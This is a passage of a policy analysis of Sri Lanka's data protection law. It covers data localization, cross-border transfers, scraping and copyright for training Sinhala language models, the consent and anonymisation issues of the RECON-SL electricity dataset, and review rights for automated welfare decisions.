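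LIRNEasia concludes from these points that governments should not conflate data protection with national security, disinformation or police access to data, because each needs its own solution. This is the most useful part of the report, since a government that follows it has to say what problem a localization rule is meant to solve. The Central Bank's direction meets that standard because it specifically requires what it is meant to secure, a working backup and access for supervisors. The 2022 rule for public authorities is less well targeted, since it would have applied the same restriction to a list of library members as to a list of intelligence officers.

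The report is less careful about adequacy decisions. It criticizes the European Union for approving only 13 countries in two years under the GDPR, but the EU approved most of them between 2000 and 2012, under an earlier directive. The pace was even slower than the report says, which strengthens its criticism and helps explain why a small regulator would want to avoid making these decisions.

LIRNEasia later extended the argument to trade within South Asia. Its *Data without borders* (2024) announced a study of Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, Nepal and Sri Lanka with a network of think tanks convened by the World Bank. It cites World Bank estimates that only 5% of South Asia's trade is within the region, compared with 25% in Southeast Asia. It suggests that shared data could make remittances cheaper, let health records follow patients across borders, and shorten waits for goods at customs.

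By December 2025 LIRNEasia was giving the objections more attention. In a Seoul talk summarised in LIRNEasia's *Data flows Archives*, senior research manager Gayani Hurulle spoke of balancing cost and efficiency against sovereignty, privacy, cybersecurity and competition.

### The case for keeping data at home

The most practical argument for localization is that it helps courts and the police get access to data. If a fraud suspect's records are on a server in Colombo, a Sri Lankan judge can order the company there to produce them. If they are abroad, investigators may need help from another government, which may respond slowly or refuse. Sri Lanka has tried to reduce the problem by joining the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and signing a protocol on electronic evidence. Contracts can help too, as the Central Bank's direction shows. But a contract helps only if the bank can enforce it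 against a foreign company, and the police have no contract with the suspect's email provider.

Foreign surveillance is another concern. A server in Singapore is subject to Singapore's law, and Sri Lankan citizens have no vote there. Moving the server to Sri Lanka solves only part of the problem, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets United States authorities require a company under their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored abroad. The law could therefore reach data in an American company's data centre in Colombo. A government worried about this needs to consider who controls the provider. The draft policy's sovereignty zones require Sri Lankan control of operations as well as a Sri Lankan location.

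Supporters of localization also see it as a source of bargaining power. Large technology companies can ignore a regulator if they have no staff or property in its country. A company that must keep a data centre there has something to lose, so it may be more willing to obey an order or negotiate a contract. The banks' trouble with standard contracts shows that the imbalance is real. But Sri Lanka is a small market, and companies might withdraw a service rather than build a data centre. The government probably has more power as a customer. The draft cloud policy uses that power by requiring contracts to cover data location, audits, and the ability to move data to another provider.

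The domestic-industry argument for keeping data in the country is that guaranteed demand would let Sri Lankan cloud companies invest, train engineers and eventually compete. It would also keep some spending at home, which matters to a country that ran short of foreign currency in 2022. In the meantime, hospitals, banks and software firms might have to buy a more expensive or less reliable service. Those firms are also part of domestic industry, and some of them export.

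### What does the economic evidence show?

The economic evidence favours open flows, though less decisively than advocates suggest. The 2021 report cites research that finds a correlation between data transfers and economic growth. Richer economies would send more data even if transfers did nothing for growth, so the correlation cannot show how much a localization law costs. The report also values digitally enabled trade at between $800 billion and $1.5 trillion in 2019, but that figure does not show how much of it would be lost under restrictions.

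Modelling by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is more relevant to the question. The OECD estimates that combining open data flows with safeguards would raise world exports by 3.6% and world GDP by 1.8%. Such models convert legal rules into changes in trade costs, then calculate how production and trade would adjust. The results depend on how accurately the modellers measure those costs and how much they think safeguards increase people's trust. The estimates are also for many countries changing their rules together.

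Sri Lanka cannot expect the same gain from changing its own law. It is one small economy, and other countries will decide whether to send data there. Its safeguards will also be weak at first, because the Act's penalties have no start date. The modelled gain comes from combining openness with trust, and from January 2027 Sri Lanka will have more openness than trust.

The regional trade figures need similar caution. Poor transport links, tariffs and political disputes also hold back trade in South Asia, so easier data transfers might speed up customs without changing the 5% share much.

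None of this evidence measures the benefits of localization, such as faster criminal investigations or protection from foreign spying. A government could reasonably accept some economic loss to protect its most sensitive files. The case for making every private hospital store its records locally is much weaker, because the costs are widespread and a binding contract can provide much of the same protection.

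### How do other Asian countries handle transfers?

India and Thailand, which D4DAsia also studied, regulate these transfers differently. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows transfers unless the government restricts a particular country. It leaves stricter rules for individual industries in place, such as the central bank's requirement to store payment data in India. Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act of 2019 is closer to the GDPR. It generally requires the destination to have adequate standards, but also allows transfers that rely on safeguards or exceptions.

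At the 2021 round table, LIRNEasia heard that Thai businesses did not need an official's permission for each transfer. Bangladesh and Pakistan were then considering local storage rules for "critical" personal data. Bangladesh proposed to give companies five years to separate this data, while Pakistan's draft had put off defining "critical". Companies cannot plan for such a rule until they know which data it covers. Sri Lanka's ministries will have the same problem if the minister uses the power to list categories without defining them clearly.

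Sri Lanka's amended rule for private companies requires less of the government than India's or Thailand's. No official has to assess or blacklist a country, which suits an Authority that is still recruiting staff. The company exporting the data has to do the work instead. A large bank can pay lawyers to study Singapore's law and check the cloud company's promises, but a small clinic will probably sign whatever standard clauses the company offers. Its patients' protection will then depend on how well the Authority drafts its directive.

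## How do data rules affect the building and use of AI in developing countries?

Data rules limit what data developers can collect to train an AI system, and they give people some protection when an organisation uses the system to make decisions about them.

### Can a developer scrape Sinhala web pages?

Suppose a small company in Colombo wants to build a Sinhala language model, a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word in a large body of writing. The company uses scraping software to copy millions of pages from news sites, blogs and forums. Many of these pages contain names, phone numbers and opinions, and a few describe someone's illness.

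The Act applies to this collection. Section 2 excludes only household use and data that are not personal, so a name that has been put online is still personal data. Natesan makes the same point in the Daily FT's *AI ambitions need a strong Data Governance foundation* (2026), rejecting the common assumption that data protection law exempts public data.

The legal ground for scraping is less certain. Natesan notes that the Act recognises legitimate interests, which the company would probably rely on for ordinary personal data. But the Act as passed in 2022 ties that ground partly to what people could reasonably expect when a controller collected their data, and someone who wrote a blog in 2012 is unlikely to have expected it to help train a language model.

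Special categories of data, such as health and religion, are a harder problem. One legal ground for processing them covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". A politician's own post about her faith would qualify, but a newspaper report about a patient's illness would not, because the newspaper published it. A school's online list of prize winners under sixteen would not qualify either, because the school published it. A university might use the ground for scientific research, but a company selling a chatbot would find it hard to do so. Filters can remove some of this material, but not reliably all of it.

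Because the company obtains the data indirectly, Schedule V also requires it to tell people its identity, its purpose, its legal basis and the source of the data, within a month at the latest. The company cannot contact everyone named on millions of pages, but the schedule lifts the duty where notice is impossible or would take "disproportionate effort". Natesan thinks a developer could claim this exception. She does not think it is enough by itself, and wants the regulator to explain how the Act applies to scraping.

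The wording supports her caution, since the exception applies "in particular" to archives and to scientific, historical or statistical research. The company could argue that these are only examples, while the regulator could reply that they show the kind of work Parliament had in mind. Even if the exception applies, the company must take other steps to protect people, including making the information public. The company would be wise to publish a list of the sites it copied, its reasons and a contact address.

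As of June 2026, the Data Protection Authority's *Downloads* page included drafts on breaches, impact assessments and transfers abroad, but nothing specifically on scraping or AI. The Authority could issue guidelines on these topics under section 51A.

Natesan compares Sri Lanka with two places that were considering looser rules in May 2026. A European Commission proposal would let AI developers rely on legitimate interests if they adopted safeguards and gave people an unconditional right to opt out. A Japanese bill would remove the need for consent to train AI on some types of personal information. Sri Lanka's Act has a weaker opt-out than the European proposal, because a controller can refuse a request on grounds such as technical feasibility. Removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult, so a company could easily use that ground to refuse.

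### Does copyright law allow the training?

The company also needs the right to copy the text. Sri Lankan copyright lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, so it covers almost everything on the Sinhala web. Section 11 of the Intellectual Property Act of 2003 permits "fair use", including copying for research, and sets out four factors for deciding whether a use is fair.

The first factor is the purpose of the use, which would favour a non-profit educational model over a commercial one. The second is the nature of the work, and copying news reports is probably easier to justify than copying novels. The third is how much of the work the developer copies, and training normally requires copying whole pages. The last is the effect on the market. A chatbot that summarises the day's news could take readers from a newspaper, while a spelling checker would hardly compete with one.

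The commercial chatbot therefore has a weak case on three of the four factors, while a university's spelling checker has a fairly good one. Natesan writes that no such dispute has yet arisen in Sri Lanka and that only a court can settle the question, so this is only a prediction. She recommends considering a licensing system, which she regards as essential for encouraging local AI models. Licence fees would go to Sinhala and Tamil writers, but if publishers set the price with large foreign companies in mind, the small company in Colombo could not afford to train a model at all.

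Natesan and Rajapakse point out that Sri Lankan copyright law has no provision for the temporary copies that computers make while transmitting or linking to material. India amended its law in 2012 to allow some of these copies. In Sri Lanka, even a search engine's temporary copies lack clear legal protection, and someone scraping the web from Colombo would need a fair use argument from the first download.

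### The RECON-SL dataset

LIRNEasia's own datasets include RECON-SL, which shows what it takes to collect local data with people's consent and how hard it is to publish the results safely. *Residential Electricity Consumption Dataset for Sri Lanka (RECON-SL)* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) describes electricity records and surveys from 4,063 homes served by the Lanka Electricity Company (LECO). Every home has monthly readings, and 1,438 have smart meters that record use every fifteen minutes. Interviewers visited up to three times between late 2023 and January 2025 to ask about residents, rooms, appliances and bills.

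Developers could use the data to forecast demand or to find homes that waste electricity. Comparable data are scarce outside Europe and North America, and a similar dataset from Pakistan covers 42 properties. Ariyaratne (2026) argues in *RECON-SL* that open datasets help researchers and policymakers because national statistical offices cannot keep up with every new question. However, LECO serves mainly the urban western coast, so a subsidy model trained on its customers could give wrong results for poor households inland. The fifteen-minute readings are also only about 20% complete for the planned period.

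The consent process was fairly thorough. A university ethics committee approved the project. Interviewers explained its purpose, obtained verbal consent and told people that LIRNEasia would link their answers to their electricity records. People could withdraw by phone or email without penalty. The Act's main duties were not in force at the time, but verbal consent could probably meet its definition of consent, which accepts an "affirmative action" as well as a written statement.

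However, consent did not cover everyone in the data. One person usually answered for the whole household, including questions about other members' ages, education and work. The smart-meter files also contain readings from homes outside the survey, which the researchers kept because they might be useful on their own. Those households gave no consent at an interview, so the case for publishing their readings depends on good anonymisation or another legal ground.

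Algama and colleagues removed names and addresses, replaced household identities with codes, and gave locations only by large administrative area. In the main paper, they write that someone might still identify a household by combining the data with other sources. But in the accompanying datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, they answer that identification is impossible, even indirectly.

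The main paper is more convincing. The files contain about 25 monthly readings for each home. Anyone with a household's old bills could search for the same sequence and then read that family's survey answers. LECO, which supplied the readings, could do this for every home. Whether homes can be identified this way matters legally because the Act does not apply to properly anonymised data. The researchers acknowledge that they had not carried out a comprehensive data protection assessment.

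Anyone may download RECON-SL, change it and use it commercially, provided they credit the source. Users had downloaded it more than 200 times by the time the paper was written. If a family withdraws consent, LIRNEasia can remove its record from the hosted files but cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded. It would be safer to publish rounded monthly totals openly and release the detailed, linked records only to researchers who sign an agreement not to identify anyone. That would put off some users, including small developers, but give families a more meaningful right to withdraw.

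### Models for local languages

LIRNEasia has a direct interest in the rules on collecting online text. Ariyaratne links to a Sinhala text collection that the organisation made from a decade of Sri Lankan Facebook content. *Roundtable Discussion on AI, Media and Misinformation* (Ameresekere, 2026) reports that Galpaya, in opening remarks at a Colombo event on 3 November 2026, described LIRNEasia's work on Sinhala and Bengali collections, which include colloquial language and local news. One project discussed that day uses language models to rank newly scraped news articles by their risk of unethical reporting.

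A public discussion that evening covered how to build models for local languages. Romesh Ranawana, who chairs GovTech's AI advisory committee, reviewed Sri Lanka's existing models and datasets and stressed the need for high-quality data. Speakers from Sarvam AI, an Indian company, and AI Singapore, which works on Southeast Asian languages, presented two other approaches. Sinhala has far fewer speakers than Hindi, so a private company has less reason to pay for Sinhala data. Public money or a regional partnership may be more realistic for Sri Lanka.

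In the Maldives in August, Galpaya had warned that a country could suddenly lose access to foreign AI systems it depended on, and suggested that local models might reduce this risk. She also said that AI could help people who read poorly if they could speak to it. Local models and voice-based AI both require local data, and voice recordings are often personal data. Like her earlier proposal for a public data repository, these statements support making more data available, but she also called the misuse of personal data a human rights harm. Ameresekere's account of the Maldives talk records no view from her on scraping or copyright.

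### When a machine refuses a welfare claim

Galpaya's main example in the Maldives was about the use of AI rather than its training. She described a poor worker who hears that a "machine" has refused an application for welfare and gets no offer of a human review.

Section 18 of the Act would give that worker some help. It lets people ask a controller to review a decision it made solely by automated means, if the decision is likely to have an "irreversible and continuous impact" on their rights. Parliament extended this to constitutional rights, which the Data Protection Authority takes to include non-discrimination, so a worker could complain that the system gave lower scores to people from one ethnic group.

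The right has several gaps:

- The Act defines automated processing as processing without any manual step, so an agency might avoid section 18 by having a clerk approve each refusal.
- An agency could argue that losing a monthly payment is not irreversible, because it can pay the money later.
- The right does not apply if a law authorises the automated decision, the person consented to it, or a contract requires it.
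- The section does not say that a human must carry out the review. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in many automated decisions.

Another of Galpaya's examples is a person who cannot get financial services because of a score drawn from social media. A lender could invoke the contract exception by arguing that it needed the automated decision to enter into a loan contract. That argument would fail if the score used the applicant's religion or political opinions, because the exception does not cover these special categories of data.

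Impact assessments are meant to catch problems before an agency starts using a system. The Act requires one before any extensive evaluation of personal data, including profiling, which covers predictions about someone's economic situation. A welfare scoring system would therefore need an assessment, and a new one whenever the agency changed the technology. The 2025 amendment reduced the regulator's role in these assessments but improved some aspects of the right to review.

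| Matter | 2022 text | After the 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Rights that a review can protect | Rights under any written law | Rights under the Constitution or any written law |
| Time to answer a request for review | No period in section 17 | One month, extendable to three |
| Grounds for refusing a review | Exceptions in section 18 | The same exceptions, plus general grounds such as technical feasibility |
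| Sending impact assessments to the Authority | Always | Only if the Authority asks in writing |
| Risks that the controller must reduce | Risks to rights under the Act or any written law | Risks to rights under the Act |
| If the controller cannot reduce a risk | It may consult the Authority, which can tell it to stop | No equivalent rule |
| High-risk uses for national security, public order or public health | Must consult the Authority | Must consult the Authority |

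The new ground for refusal could weaken the worker's position. An agency that bought its system from a private supplier might say it cannot review a decision because it does not know how the system works. The worker could appeal to the Authority, but section 18 and the right of appeal have no start date.

The change to impact assessments can reasonably be defended, because a regulator with few staff could not read every assessment and can concentrate on the most dangerous uses by asking for particular ones. Hans Wijayasuriya, the President's adviser, described the amended law to Biometric Update as friendly to innovation. But the Authority must now know about a system before it can ask for its assessment, and welfare scoring is not one of the uses that require consultation. A public register of automated systems in government would solve much of this problem at little cost.

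From 1 January 2027, the date in the Gazette of Sri Lanka, the agency will have to assess the risks of a scoring system. It will also have to tell applicants about fully automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The worker may therefore learn that the decision was fully automated before they have any right under the Act to ask for a review.

### What should the rules protect?

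Galpaya observed in the Maldives that guidelines define terms such as "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" differently. She suggested asking what a country wants to protect, and starting with the human and socio-economic rights in United Nations conventions, because so many countries have accepted them. This would make the debate more concrete and show how much lies outside data protection law, including job losses and the cost to taxpayers of large AI investments, which were among her other examples.

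Stricter privacy rules would also not make AI more affordable. Galpaya said that AI subscriptions cost about $20 a month and that companies do not adjust the price for purchasing power. For comparison, she cited the international target that internet data should cost less than 2% of a person's monthly income. By that standard, only someone earning more than $1,000 a month could afford a $20 subscription. Free versions help, but they usually have tighter limits. Local models trained on available data might be cheaper.

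### Should data governance come before AI?

In her May 2026 article, Natesan argues that Sri Lanka should settle how it collects, shares, structures and protects data before it turns to algorithms and applications. She describes data as the foundation of an AI system, and fears that unclear rules will damage public trust and the quality of the systems. She notes that the government still has not adopted its information classification policy or its 2013 data-sharing policy. Much government data is of little use to AI developers unless officials convert it to a form computers can read.

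The draft National AI Strategy proposes using AI in public services and businesses to speed up development. According to Natesan, it also recognises the need for a data governance framework, which she calls a crucial step. This is welcome, but the government has already left several data policies unfinished. A strategy that sets dates for opening particular datasets, names the officials responsible and funds the work would be more useful than another general framework.

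Natesan's order of work makes sense for government records, because officials cannot safely share data they have not classified. It is less convincing as a rule for all AI policy, because ministries and banks can buy finished systems from abroad without waiting for a data-sharing policy, and good data would not guarantee the welfare applicant a human review. Sri Lanka needs rules on how organisations use AI at the same time as rules on data.

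### Strict rules or easier access?

The best argument for strict rules is that mistakes are hard to undo. A company cannot easily remove a person from a trained model, and a research group cannot recall a public dataset. Foreign companies can also profit more than local ones from free data, because they have more computers, engineers and customers. RECON-SL's licence lets any of them build a commercial product from Sri Lankan households' data without paying the households or LIRNEasia. If developers had to get permission or buy licences, the people who supplied the data would have some bargaining power.

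The best argument for easier access is that strict rules may stop only local developers. Large foreign companies have probably copied much of the Sinhala web already, and Sri Lanka has little power to punish them. But the Authority can inspect the office of a company in Colombo and hold its directors responsible. If the rules are too costly for that company, Sri Lankans will depend even more on foreign models, which may understand Sinhala and Tamil poorly. The people Galpaya hopes to help with voice services could lose the most.

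The case for access is stronger for text that people chose to publish, provided that developers announce what they collect, filter out sensitive details and honour requests to opt out. Strict rules are easier to justify for household records and anything about health or children, because a leak could do lasting harm and researchers can work under access agreements. Neither argument justifies denying the welfare applicant a review, since reviewing a decision doesn't reduce the data available to developers.
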